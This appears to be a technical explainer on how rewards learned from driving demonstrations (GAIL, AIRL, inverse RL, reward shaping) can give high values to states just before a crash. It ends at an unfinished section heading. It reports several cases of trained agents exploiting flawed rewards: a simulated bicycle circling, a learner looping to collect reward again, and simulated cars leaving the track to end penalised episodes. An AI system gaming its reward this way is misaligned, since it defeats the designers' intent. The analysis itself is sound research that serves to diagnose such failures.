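# How Rewards Learned from Demonstrations Can Favour the Moments Before a Crash

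## How a system learns a reward from demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a system to behave like an expert, using recordings of the expert's behaviour called demonstrations. The expert may be a human driver or an existing control program. Some methods copy the expert's actions directly. Others use the demonstrations to build a reward function, a formula or neural network that gives a number to each moment of behaviour, and then train the system to collect as much reward as it can. Such a function can rank ordinary behaviour sensibly and still give a high number to a dangerous moment, such as the second before a car runs into a stopped vehicle. The example of one car following another along a highway can introduce nearly all the terms needed to explain how that could happen.

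### One car following another

The state describes the situation at one instant, including the speed of the following car, the gap to the car ahead, how fast that gap is shrinking, and the position in the lane. The action is what the car does next. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, described each state with 51 numbers, most of them distances and closing speeds along 20 simulated laser beams. Their policies were mostly neural networks that turned those numbers into an acceleration and a turn rate ten times a second. An episode is one run from start to finish. In their simulator, an episode lasted at most ten seconds and ended early if the car collided, left the road or drove backwards.

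The reward is the number for a single step. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) used a discount factor of γ = 0.95 with five time steps per second. A reward one second away therefore counts for 77% of its full value, and a reward ten seconds away for about 8%.

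Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return, so the difference between reward and return matters. Suppose a designer gives +1 for each step of smooth following, 0 for each step of hard braking and −100 for a collision. If a car is one second from hitting a stopped lorry and keeps rolling, it earns +1 for each of five steps and then −100 for the collision, for a discounted return of about −73. If it brakes hard enough to stop, it earns 0 for those five steps but avoids the collision. Rolling on therefore earns more reward than braking at each step before the collision, but its return is much lower.

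### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning does not use rewards. Engineers split the demonstrations into pairs of a state and the action the expert took in it, then train a network to output that action when given that state. For continuous actions such as steering, the usual measure of error is the squared difference between the network's action and the expert's (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). The network does not have to drive during training.

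Suppose the cloned policy is now driving and steers slightly too far to the right. Human drivers rarely travel along the edge of the road, so the training pairs contain few examples from there, and the policy's next action is likely to be worse than its last. That takes the car further from anything in the recordings. Researchers call this compounding error. It results from covariate shift, the mismatch between the states in the recordings and the states the policy reaches. According to Santana, the first error can come from networks too small to reproduce the expert's decisions, noisy sensors, or experts who themselves overshoot a turn or hesitate.

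Cloning works well over short stretches. Kuefler and colleagues found that it beat their alternative over horizons of about two seconds, after which its errors accumulated. This weakness can be addressed without learning a reward. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) lets the learner drive, has the expert supply the right action for each state the learner reached, and adds those answers to the training pairs. This deals with the unfamiliar states directly, but it needs an expert to be available throughout training, and a company working from archived traffic recordings cannot go back and question the drivers.

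### Inferring a reward

The alternative to learning a reward is to write it by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging into congested traffic. The designer might give +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the neighbouring car, and −1 for an action that does the opposite. This rewards only speed matching, so a car could match speeds perfectly and still cut in a metre ahead of the vehicle behind. The designer then has to add a term for the gap, weigh it against the first, and probably add another for harsh braking. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, add that a system optimising a reward can exploit flaws in that reward in ways the designer never wanted. Recording competent drivers is much easier than designing a reward that avoids these problems.

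Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the recordings and works backwards. It assumes that the expert was maximising some unknown reward, and searches for a reward function that would explain what the expert did. In the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum of features,

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … ,

where each φ measures something about state s and action a, such as the gap to the car ahead, and each weight w sets how much that feature counts. The algorithm adjusts the weights, finds a policy that does well under them, compares that policy with the expert, and adjusts again. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the hoped-for benefit with a robot that learns to cross a city from example routes. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction and has nothing to go on at a junction the expert never visited. A reward that favours fast roads with few stop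 signs applies at both.

Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. Arora and Doshi note that even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes every policy equally good, including the expert's. IRL algorithms therefore need an extra rule for choosing among the candidates. One family chooses the reward that separates the expert from other policies by the widest margin. Another, maximum-entropy IRL, chooses the reward that adds the fewest assumptions beyond what the demonstrations require.

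This ambiguity may not matter much to someone who only wants a good policy. Gammelli and colleagues argue that if the vectors of discounted feature totals for the learner's and expert's policies differ by at most ε, then the policies' returns also differ by at most ε under any weight vector of length at most one. That includes the true weights, whatever they are. But the guarantee covers the return of the whole policy, not the recovered reward for any particular state, and it depends on the features being able to express what the expert cared about.

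### The adversarial loop

Many IRL algorithms are slow, because every new guess at the reward calls for another round of reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed a way around this, and adversarial imitation learning has grown from their method, GAIL. It trains two networks in turn. One is the policy. The other is a discriminator, a classifier that takes a state and an action and outputs D, the probability that the pair came from the demonstrations. (Ho and Ermon's own D runs the other way, high for the learner. Santana notes that most modern implementations have reversed it.)

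Each round begins with the current policy driving in a simulator while the software records every state and action. The policy starts out random, so the data from early rounds should include a lot of swerving and crashing.

Next the discriminator trains on a mixture of those pairs, labelled 0, and pairs from the demonstrations, labelled 1. Some versions also give it the state that follows the action, as *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes. Training minimises −ln D on each demonstration pair and −ln(1 − D) on each policy pair, so confident mistakes add far more loss than less confident ones. For a demonstration pair, an output of D = 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1. The labels record only where each pair came from, not whether it is safe or dangerous.

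The system then computes the policy's reward from D, using a formula that rises as D rises. In GAIL the formula is −ln(1 − D), and other versions use different ones. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses this reward to update the policy, making actions more likely if they led to high returns and less likely if they led to low ones. Ho and Ermon capped the size of each update so that a noisy estimate could not ruin the policy. The policy then drives again, and the next round starts.

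Santana traces a single round with made-up scores. The expert's trajectory gets 0.9 and the learner's gets 0.3. The policy update raises the learner's score to 0.7. Then the discriminator trains on the new driving, and the score for that same driving drops to 0.5. The reward measures how well the discriminator can currently tell the learner's driving from the expert's, so it can change even when the driving doesn't. Ideally the loop ends when the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart. Kuefler and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward may differ a lot from whatever human drivers are maximising and still steer the policy into the kinds of situation that human drivers get into.

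This works as a way of producing policies, often very well. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid run without falling, cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. However, cloning needed less data on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. GAIL also needed a lot of interaction with the simulator, about as much as reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert from the true reward.

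In a recent driving study, Konstantinidis and colleagues compared behavioural cloning with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a relative of GAIL that structures the discriminator so that a reward function can be recovered from it. The demonstrations were 931 minutes of traffic at roundabouts, intersections and merges. In ten-second simulations where the learned policy drove every vehicle, 10.61% of vehicles collided under the cloned policy and 0.65% under the adversarial one. Yet the typical distance between simulated and recorded positions was nearly the same, 14.35 metres against 13.63, so checking only how closely the cars followed the recordings would have shown little difference between the two policies.

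However, these collision rates describe only the finished policy, not the reward the discriminator gave to the moments before the collisions that still happened.

### What the recordings leave out

Competent drivers hardly ever crash, so recordings of their driving contain almost no crashes. Kuefler and colleagues, who used 45 minutes of traffic data from each of two Californian highways, note that driving datasets rarely show how people behave in collisions or off the road. They raise this as a problem for cloning, which has no examples to copy in those situations, but it is also a problem for learned rewards.

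A recording of a driver braking behind a stopped lorry shows that braking is better than hitting it, but not how much better. Collision penalties of 100 and 10,000 might both lead to exactly the same braking, in which case an algorithm that fits the recording has no basis for choosing between them. The difference matters when a policy has to weigh a small chance of a collision against a delay that is certain, because the better choice then depends on the size of the penalty.

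Kuefler and colleagues argue that reward-based training has an advantage because a reward exists for every state and action, so the learner gets a signal even in unusual situations. They add that rewards can separate mildly bad events, such as hard braking, from very bad ones, such as a collision. Both points hold if the reward is correct. A learned reward also produces a number for every state, but in states the demonstrations don't cover, that number is an extrapolation, and no one can tell this from the number alone.

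In the adversarial loop, the learner supplies some of the crashes that the recordings lack. These crashes go into the discriminator's training set with the label 0, and they should be easy to classify. In the experiments of Kuefler and colleagues, the state included a flag that switches to 1 when the car is in a collision. But the flag is 0 both in crash-free recordings and in the learner's driving until contact, so a second before a crash the discriminator has to rely on the distances and closing speeds.

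This report is about the moments before a crash, and in some of them the policy can no longer prevent it. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, with no room to swerve and brakes that can slow it by at most 8 metres per second each second. It needs 25 metres to stop. If the gap is 20 metres, the car will hit the lorry whatever the policy does. If the gap is 40 metres, a policy that brakes now will stop in time, but one that carries on for another second will be 20 metres from the lorry and unable to avoid it.

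A state of either sort is a precursor state, meaning a state shortly before a collision or other failure, from which the failure is likely or unavoidable under the current policy. Whether a state is a precursor therefore depends on the policy. The same 40-metre gap is a precursor state if the policy keeps its speed, but ordinary driving if it brakes. What reward does a function learned from demonstrations assign to precursor states, and what will a system trained to maximise that reward do when it approaches one?

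## When a positive reward before a crash is an error

Whether a positive reward in a precursor state is an error depends on how the returns of the paths open to the car compare. As with the car rolling towards the lorry, a trained system may still avoid the crash if braking has the higher return, and it may crash even when the precursor state has a negative reward if braking has a still lower return.

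### Adding up the rewards

A car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stopped car 30 metres ahead, and each step lasts one second. Suppose a learned reward gives +1 for holding speed at gaps of 30, 20 and 10 metres, perhaps because the demonstrations contain a lot of steady driving. The crash then ends the episode with a reward of 0. The car could instead brake for two seconds, stop 20 metres from the other car and wait there, with a reward of 0.5 at every step.

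Over ten steps without discounting, the returns are:

- holding speed: 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3
- braking: 10 × 0.5 = 5

A policy that maximises the return will therefore brake, even though holding speed earns twice as much at every step before the crash. But if braking earns only 0.2 a step, its return is 2 and crashing has the higher return. The rewards along the crash path are the same in both cases, so no one could find the error by looking at that path alone.

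The result also depends on how many steps the planner sums over. At 0.5 a step, braking needs more than six steps to exceed the crash path's total of 3. A planner that summed rewards over only the next five steps would get 3 for crashing and 2.5 for braking, and would choose to crash.

Discounting has a similar effect, because it shrinks the rewards that braking earns later. Suppose there is no time limit and the car can go on waiting indefinitely at 0.5 a step. The return from braking is then

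0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ),

and the return from holding speed is

1 + γ + γ² = (1 − γ³) / (1 − γ).

The denominators are equal and positive, so crashing has the higher return when 1 − γ³ > 0.5. This is true when γ³ < 0.5, or γ is below about 0.794.

The discount factor applies once per step, and steps are often much shorter than a second, so even a factor close to 1 can be this low per second. The factor that Konstantinidis and colleagues used comes to about 0.774 per second. At that rate, crashing would score 2.37 in this example and braking 2.21. A penalty of 0.4 for the crash would be enough to make braking score higher again. The reward that Konstantinidis and colleagues learned had different values, so this example doesn't show that it favoured crashes.

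### Rewards that cancel along the path

A reward can sometimes rise all the way to a crash without changing which policy is best. The explanation comes from research on reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide a system while it learns.

Shaping can easily go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm that rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

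Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, the bicycle would now lose as much for riding away from the goal as it gained for riding towards it, so a full circle would earn nothing extra. Ng and colleagues proved that the same policies are optimal with and without these additions. They also showed that no other kind of addition guarantees this unless one knows more about the environment.

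For the theorem to hold, the potential must depend only on the state, and γ must be the same discount factor as in the return. If there is no discounting, every policy must also eventually reach an absorbing state where no further reward is available, and the potential there must be zero.

It is easiest to see why this works, and how it can fail, by adding up the shaping terms along a path. Every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum for a path of N steps:

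shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every path from a given state, so it can't change which path is best. Different actions can lead to different final states, so the final potential Φ(s_N) has to be zero wherever a path stops to avoid changing which path is best.

Suppose the potential in the stopped-car example is (30 − gap)/5. It is 0 at 30 metres, 2 at 20 metres and 4 at 10 metres, and it drops to zero when the episode ends, whether through a crash or the time limit. With no discount, and 0.5 a step for braking, the rewards are:

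| Step | Holding speed: reward | Holding speed: shaping | Braking: reward | Braking: shaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1 | +2 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 | +1 | +2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | +1 (then crash) | −4 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 4 to 9 | | | +0.5 each | 0 |
| 10 | | | +0.5 (time limit) | −2 |
| Total | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

For the first two steps, holding speed now earns 3 a step, while braking earns 2 and then 1. The reward favours closing the gap more strongly than before, but the returns are still 3 and 5. If each step lasted a tenth of a second, the shaping bonus would continue for 29 steps and the −5.8 that cancels it would all fall in the last tenth of a second, so someone who checked the reward one second before impact would see only the bonus.

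If the simulator computes the shaping term only while the episode continues, it omits the −4. The crash path keeps its two earlier +2 terms, and its return rises to 7. Braking still returns 5 if its +2 is subtracted at the time limit, so crashing has the higher return. If the simulator omits that subtraction too, both paths return 7. A different bug would be to apply the potential formula at the moment of contact, when the gap is zero, which would give the crash state a potential of 6 and the crash path a return of 9.

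Grześ once recommended setting the last shaping term to zero. In his 2017 paper, he explains that this fails because the states just before the ending can have different potentials too, and the last term cancels them. He also gives an example where the ending itself has the wrong potential. One ending gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The shaped reward is higher for the second ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. He instead sets the potential to zero at whatever state a path stops in, including when a time limit cuts the path off. The same state can keep its usual potential when a path passes through it.

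Driving researchers have often used shaping without checking whether it is safe in this sense. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and judged that at least 13 included shaping, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes could discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. They examined eight of the 13 in detail, and none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged. People had written all these rewards by hand, so a reader could at least inspect the terms. A learned reward is often a single number from a neural network, which makes it harder to tell how much of it will cancel later.

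### Why the recordings fit many rewards

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition from the definition of an optimal policy. Let V(s′) be the return from state s′ if the system follows the expert's policy from there. Then in every state,

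average V(s′) after the expert's action ≥ average V(s′) after any other action.

This is a set of inequalities, so a range of rewards usually fits. In the stopped-car example, if the sum covers ten undiscounted steps, any braking reward above 0.3 a step explains an expert's choice to brake. With the braking reward at 0.5 a step, any reward below +2 for the crash itself fits that choice, including a positive one such as +1.9.

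More detailed assumptions about the expert narrow the range. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the expert takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains that, under this model, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference in their long-run value. An expert who brakes 9 times for each time they hold speed values braking 2.2 units more than holding speed, and one who brakes 99 times for each time values it 4.6 units more. We can therefore estimate how much worse the expert's mistakes are from how often they occur, if there are enough of them to count. We can't tell from recordings with no crashes whether a driver would hold speed once in ten thousand times or once in a million.

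Even unlimited data from such an expert would not fully determine the reward. Kang cites earlier work in econometrics and machine learning showing that two rewards on states and actions produce the same maximum-entropy policy exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping. For episodes of fixed length, the formula in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves the reward undetermined in the same way, except that the free term must be zero at the final step, as in Grześ's analysis.

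That freedom lets a designer remove all sign of danger from a state's value. The designer could set each state's potential equal to the best return available from it. Klassen notes that the best return under the shaped reward is then zero everywhere. A car on an empty road and a car that has to brake hard to avoid a lorry would both have a best return of zero, but the best policy would not change.

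Something similar can happen in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method in the driving study by Konstantinidis and colleagues. The discriminator contains a score made up of a reward term and a shaping term, which training is meant to separate. Kang shows that if training ends perfectly and the outcome of each action is certain, the whole score equals the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking the action. If the expert brakes with probability 0.9 when a lorry is close, braking there scores about −0.1. Any action the expert takes with probability 0.9 on an empty road gets the same score, so the score ranks actions within a state but doesn't measure how dangerous the state is.

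Recovering the reward term on its own further assumes that the reward depends only on the state, that the outcomes of actions are certain, and that the data cover a sufficiently connected set of states. Traffic does not fit the second assumption well, because other drivers are unpredictable. Economists often assume instead that they already know the reward for one particular action in every state. In Kang's example, a model of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost is known. It is hard to think of a driving action whose reward an engineer would know in every situation.

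### Which differences are harmless

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the rewards that fit the data would all lead to the same result in the intended use. If they would, it doesn't matter which one the algorithm finds. When the goal is an optimal policy in the same environment, potential-based shaping is harmless, and so is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Adding the same constant to every step's reward can change which policy is optimal if a crash shortens the episode, because the constant is then added more times on a longer path.

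States the expert never visits are a bigger problem. Skalse and colleagues show that if the expert always takes an optimal action, the demonstrations leave the reward in those states almost unconstrained. The main restriction is that the reward must not make entering them more attractive than what the expert did.

In the stopped-car example, the expert brakes at 30 metres and so never reaches a gap of 10 metres at full speed. Suppose the learned reward gives −60 for holding speed at 20 metres and +50 for holding speed at 10 metres. From the original starting point, the crash path returns 1 − 60 + 50 = −9, which is less than the 5 from braking, so the reward fits the expert's choice.

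But another car might cut in and leave a gap of 10 metres. A car with good brakes, able to slow by 8 metres per second each second, could still stop in a little over 6 metres. Under this reward, though, holding speed earns 50 without the −60, because the car never passed through the step where that penalty applies. Crashing therefore scores much higher than stopping. An imitation policy could also reach such states through its own small errors, as happens with behavioural cloning.

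The recordings don't rule out those numbers, although no sensible engineer would choose them and an algorithm that prefers simple or smooth rewards might never produce them. Any protection therefore has to come from the algorithm's other assumptions. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) suggests penalising rewards that make actions absent from the demonstrations look optimal. This could help with the +50, but it would also penalise rewards that favour a sensible manoeuvre no demonstrator happened to need.

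Maximum-entropy theory assumes that the expert takes every action with some probability and so, given unlimited data, visits every reachable state. Real recordings are finite and can miss some of these states, so the problem remains in practice. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to continuous states, such as positions and speeds. In that setting, the reward is determined only up to potential-based shaping and changes on paths that have zero probability under the expert's policy.

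A difference that is harmless in one environment can also matter in another. In a training simulator with only dry roads, braking at 30 metres might always stop the car in time. Data from that simulator would place no limit on the reward for braking and then hitting the car ahead, because this never happens there. It can happen on an icy road, and the learned reward might give it any value. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on the next state. Wherever the effects of actions change, a reward that was equivalent to the true one in training can take essentially any average value. Their result relies on that dependence, so it doesn't directly apply to every form of learned reward.

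### A criterion for error

These considerations lead to a fairly simple criterion. **A learned reward is wrong if, from some state, a path that ends in an avoidable crash has a higher return than a safe path available from the same state.**

The two paths have to start from the same state because shaping shifts all returns from a given state by the same amount, so the shift cancels when the returns are compared. It doesn't cancel if one path starts at a gap of 30 metres and the other at 10, so a higher score for a dangerous state than for a safe one is only weak evidence of an error.

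The crash has to be avoidable because otherwise there is no safe path to compare it with. In the earlier case of a car at 20 metres per second, 20 metres from a lorry, even full braking leads to a collision. A positive reward there is not an error under this criterion. It becomes one if it raises the return of the whole crash path above that of braking from an earlier state, when the car could still have stopped. (The reward should still favour braking in the unavoidable case, since this cuts the impact speed from 20 metres per second to about 9. Checking that means comparing one crash with another.)

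Both returns must also use the discount factor, time limit and end-of-episode rules that the system will use in training or planning. The reward of 0.5 for braking meets the criterion over ten undiscounted steps but not over five, so the criterion applies to the reward and those settings together. In adversarial imitation learning, the discriminator keeps changing, so a result for one round may not hold for the next.

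A reward can fail the criterion without making the best policy crash. Suppose the car could also swerve onto the verge and stop there, earning 0.1 a step for a return of 1. Crashing has a return of 3, so the reward ranks those two paths wrongly, but braking still has a return of 5, and a perfectly trained policy would brake. Training is rarely perfect, though, and until a policy learned to brake effectively, the reward would push it away from the verge and towards the stopped car. If crashing instead has a higher return than every safe path, better training makes a crash more likely.

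Researchers have already used comparisons of this kind to find errors in hand-written rewards. Knox and colleagues estimated undiscounted returns for nine published driving rewards, and seven gave a higher return to crashing halfway through a journey than to staying parked.

A reward can pass the criterion and still be unsafe, because the criterion compares paths whose outcomes are certain. Suppose the stopped car might move off in time. If it does, holding speed returns 8; if it doesn't, holding speed ends in a crash and returns 3. Braking returns 5 either way. The crash returns less than braking, as it should, but if the stopped car moves off with probability p, holding speed has an expected return of 8p + 3(1 − p). That is more than 5 whenever p is above 0.4, so a system trained on this reward would hold speed even with a nearly 60% chance of crashing.

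## How ending the episode at a crash can make crashing pay

Training software usually ends an episode when the car crashes, so a car that crashes collects fewer rewards than one that drives on. Missing the remaining rewards lowers the return if they are positive and raises it if they are negative.

### The sign of the reward

Most adversarial methods compute the reward from the discriminator's output D with one of three formulas. GAIL uses −ln(1 − D), which is always positive. Some implementations use ln D, which is always negative. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses ln D − ln(1 − D), which is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when it is below.

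| Reward formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| ln D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rise with D, so they rank individual steps in the same order. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* explains that if every episode has the same length, the choice between them only affects how training measures the mismatch between the learner's behaviour and the expert's.

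The choice matters much more when some episodes end early. To estimate how good a step is, a reinforcement learning algorithm adds the reward for that step to the discounted value of the next state. When the episode ends, there is no next state, so the software leaves that value out, which is the same as setting it to zero. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes this as entering an absorbing state, which the system never leaves and where the reward is zero at every step, and points out that GAIL and AIRL both assign this zero implicitly. Someone who writes a reward by hand can choose the other rewards with the zero in mind, but here the other rewards depend on D.

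Suppose a car is at an early stage of training and the discriminator easily recognises its driving, so that every step scores −1. (Under the AIRL formula, this corresponds to a D of about 0.27.) With a discount factor of 0.95 and a limit of 50 steps, as in the driving study by Konstantinidis and colleagues, the returns are:

- driving on for all 50 steps: −(1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁴⁹) = −18.5
- crashing after two steps: −(1 + 0.95) = −1.95

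Crashing has the higher return because it ends the episode, which stops the penalties. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara call this termination bias in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020). If every step scored +1 instead, driving on would return 18.5 and crashing 1.95. They call this preference for longer episodes survival bias.

Survival bias discourages a driving system from crashing, but it also discourages every other way of ending the episode, including arriving at the destination.

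### Going round in circles

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem using a task with only three states: a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the midpoint and then to the goal. A learner could instead go from the midpoint back to the start, then to the midpoint again and on to the goal.

Half the expert's steps go from the start to the midpoint and half go from the midpoint to the goal. Of the learner's four steps, half go from the start to the midpoint, a quarter go back, and a quarter reach the goal. An ideal discriminator compares these shares and outputs D = 0.5 for the step to the midpoint, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. The rewards under −ln(1 − D) are 0.69, 1.10 and 0, respectively.

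With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the detour has a return of 2.44. The step back gives no reward, but it lets the learner collect the reward of 0.69 a second time. With these rewards, the expert's route has the higher return only if the discount factor is below about 0.73.

They also tested how much a learner could achieve from the sign of the reward alone, using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. They froze the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the robot received a reward of 0.69 at every step whatever it did. Without any demonstrations, it reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning. A driving policy trained with GAIL's reward could likewise avoid collisions only because a collision ends the episode and stops the positive rewards, so a low collision rate is weak evidence that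 the discriminator can detect danger.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* found the same effect in a much larger study, of more than 500,000 trained agents. In five of its ten tasks, episodes could end early, and longer episodes tended to go with better behaviour. On those tasks, −ln(1 − D) performed much better than the other formulas when the software assigned the ending a reward of zero. Its advantage disappeared when the discriminator learned a reward for the ending. The researchers concluded that much of the learning had come from the sign of the reward rather than from imitating the expert.

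### Learning a reward for the ending

Kostrikov and colleagues had proposed learning a reward for the ending as the solution. They add an absorbing state after the last step of each finished episode, in both the demonstrations and the learner's data. This state is an input with one flag set to 1 and every other number set to 0. The discriminator scores it like any other state, so it gets its own reward.

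In the car example, suppose the episode has no time limit, so that driving on at −1 a step returns −20. If the absorbing state earns −1 a step, crashing after two steps also returns −20, and the car gains nothing by ending the episode. If the absorbing state earns −2 a step, crashing returns −38.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block or push one block against another. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset supplied the demonstrations. With −ln(1 − D) and no learned reward for the ending, the arm failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. It quickly learned to imitate the person when that reward was added.

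The same problem affects methods without a discriminator. IQ-Learn, for example, learns the long-run value of each action and derives the reward from it. *LS-IQ* (2023) criticises IQ-Learn for assuming that absorbing states have a value of zero, and found that this assumption kept the agent from reaching the goal consistently. *LS-IQ* learns the value of those states instead. *RAPID* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) adapted this family of methods to drones flying at high speed through forests and around buildings. It counts both reaching the goal and colliding as absorbing states, and notes that these states become especially hard to define and manage when a system works from images and chooses continuous actions.

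Jena and colleagues pointed out a problem with the method of Kostrikov and colleagues when an episode can end in either an arrival or a crash, because every ending leads to the same absorbing state. If the demonstrations include cars that arrive at their destinations, the discriminator learns that experts end up in this state and gives it a high score, which a car also receives after crashing. The discriminator can still give a low score to the step on which the car hits something. But the car collects the absorbing state's reward for ever, so with a discount factor of 0.95, that reward counts 19 times as much as the reward for the crash step.

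The opposite could happen if the recordings stop after ten seconds with every car still driving. The demonstrations would then contain no absorbing states, while the learner's crashes would produce many. The discriminator would treat these states as a sign of the learner, and the learned reward would penalise crashing. How the recordings were cut could therefore determine whether the learned reward discourages crashes.

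### A reward that can take either sign

Jena and colleagues proposed the simpler solution of using the AIRL formula, which they call neutral because it can be positive or negative. They justify it with an idealised discriminator that gives +R for an action the expert would take and −R for any other. To go round in circles, the learner has to take some actions the expert wouldn't, and the negative rewards for these cancel what it gained. To end the episode the wrong way, it has to take at least one such action, so it again scores less than the expert. If the discriminator gave 0 instead of −R, circling would have a higher return than the expert's behaviour at any discount factor above about 0.62.

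They tested the idea on small grid worlds, three of which could end in failure as well as success. In GoToDoor, the episode ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts. In RedBlueDoors, it has to open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode either way. In DistShift, it has to cross a room without touching lava. These are the shares of runs that succeeded:

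| Reward | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −ln(1 − D) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ln D | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned reward for the ending | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The neutral formula did best on all three. Each figure comes from only 60 runs, 20 for each of three trained policies, and the third row is a reimplementation of Kostrikov and colleagues' method with a different learning algorithm. In the lava task, a constant reward of −0.69, with no trained discriminator, got the agent safely across in 65% of runs, which shows how much a bias can contribute to solving a task.

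The theoretical argument assumes that the learner can earn +R whenever it likes by acting as the expert would, but early in training it doesn't know how. If nearly everything it tries scores −R, it faces the choice between −18.5 and −1.95. Kostrikov and colleagues had already described this problem in 2018. They noted that an untrained policy is easy to distinguish from the expert, so the AIRL formula gives mostly negative rewards at first, and learners often end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

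This happened when Konstantinidis and colleagues used the AIRL formula for driving in early 2025. Their simulator removed a car if it collided, left the track or reached the end of its route. The discriminator usually classified the cars' behaviour correctly, so the average reward was negative, and the cars left the track immediately.

The grid worlds were probably easier because an expert's run took only about ten steps and the agent could match each of the expert's moves exactly. Driving uses continuous accelerations and steering angles, and a policy in training varies them at random to explore. Konstantinidis and colleagues note that this randomness makes simulated driving easy to detect. When training the discriminator, they added similar noise to the recorded drivers' actions to make recorded and simulated driving harder to tell apart.

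### Adding 5 to every step

To stop the cars leaving the track, they also added 5 to the reward for every step. In the worked example, each step now earns 4 instead of −1, so driving on returns 73.8 and crashing after two steps returns 7.8.

This repair also makes most of the rewards before a crash positive. With the 5 added, a step scores below zero only if D is less than about 0.0067, meaning the discriminator assigns a probability above 99.3% to the step having come from the learner. A reward of +4 a second before a collision would combine −1 from the discriminator with the constant 5, which is there to prevent crashes and does so because a car that stays on the road keeps collecting it. Someone who saw only the total could easily and wrongly conclude that the system had learned to favour crashing.

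A constant added to the reward at each step must be large enough to make braking score higher than crashing. Suppose a car is two seconds, or ten simulator steps, from hitting a stopped vehicle. Holding speed looks ordinary to the discriminator and scores 0 a step before the constant is added. Braking hard and then standing still looks unusual and scores −3 a step for the full 50 steps. With a constant of 5, holding speed has a discounted return of 40.1 and braking has 36.9, so the reward still favours the crash. Braking has the higher return only if the constant is above about 5.3.

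In robot manipulation, researchers sometimes shift the reward in the opposite direction. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes a method that calculates an upper limit for the learned reward and subtracts it, so that the reward is negative at every step. The tasks end when the robot succeeds, so a positive reward would encourage it to delay finishing. A driving episode can end in an arrival or a crash, so a shift that discourages crashing also discourages arriving.

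### Does the constant leave the best behaviour unchanged?

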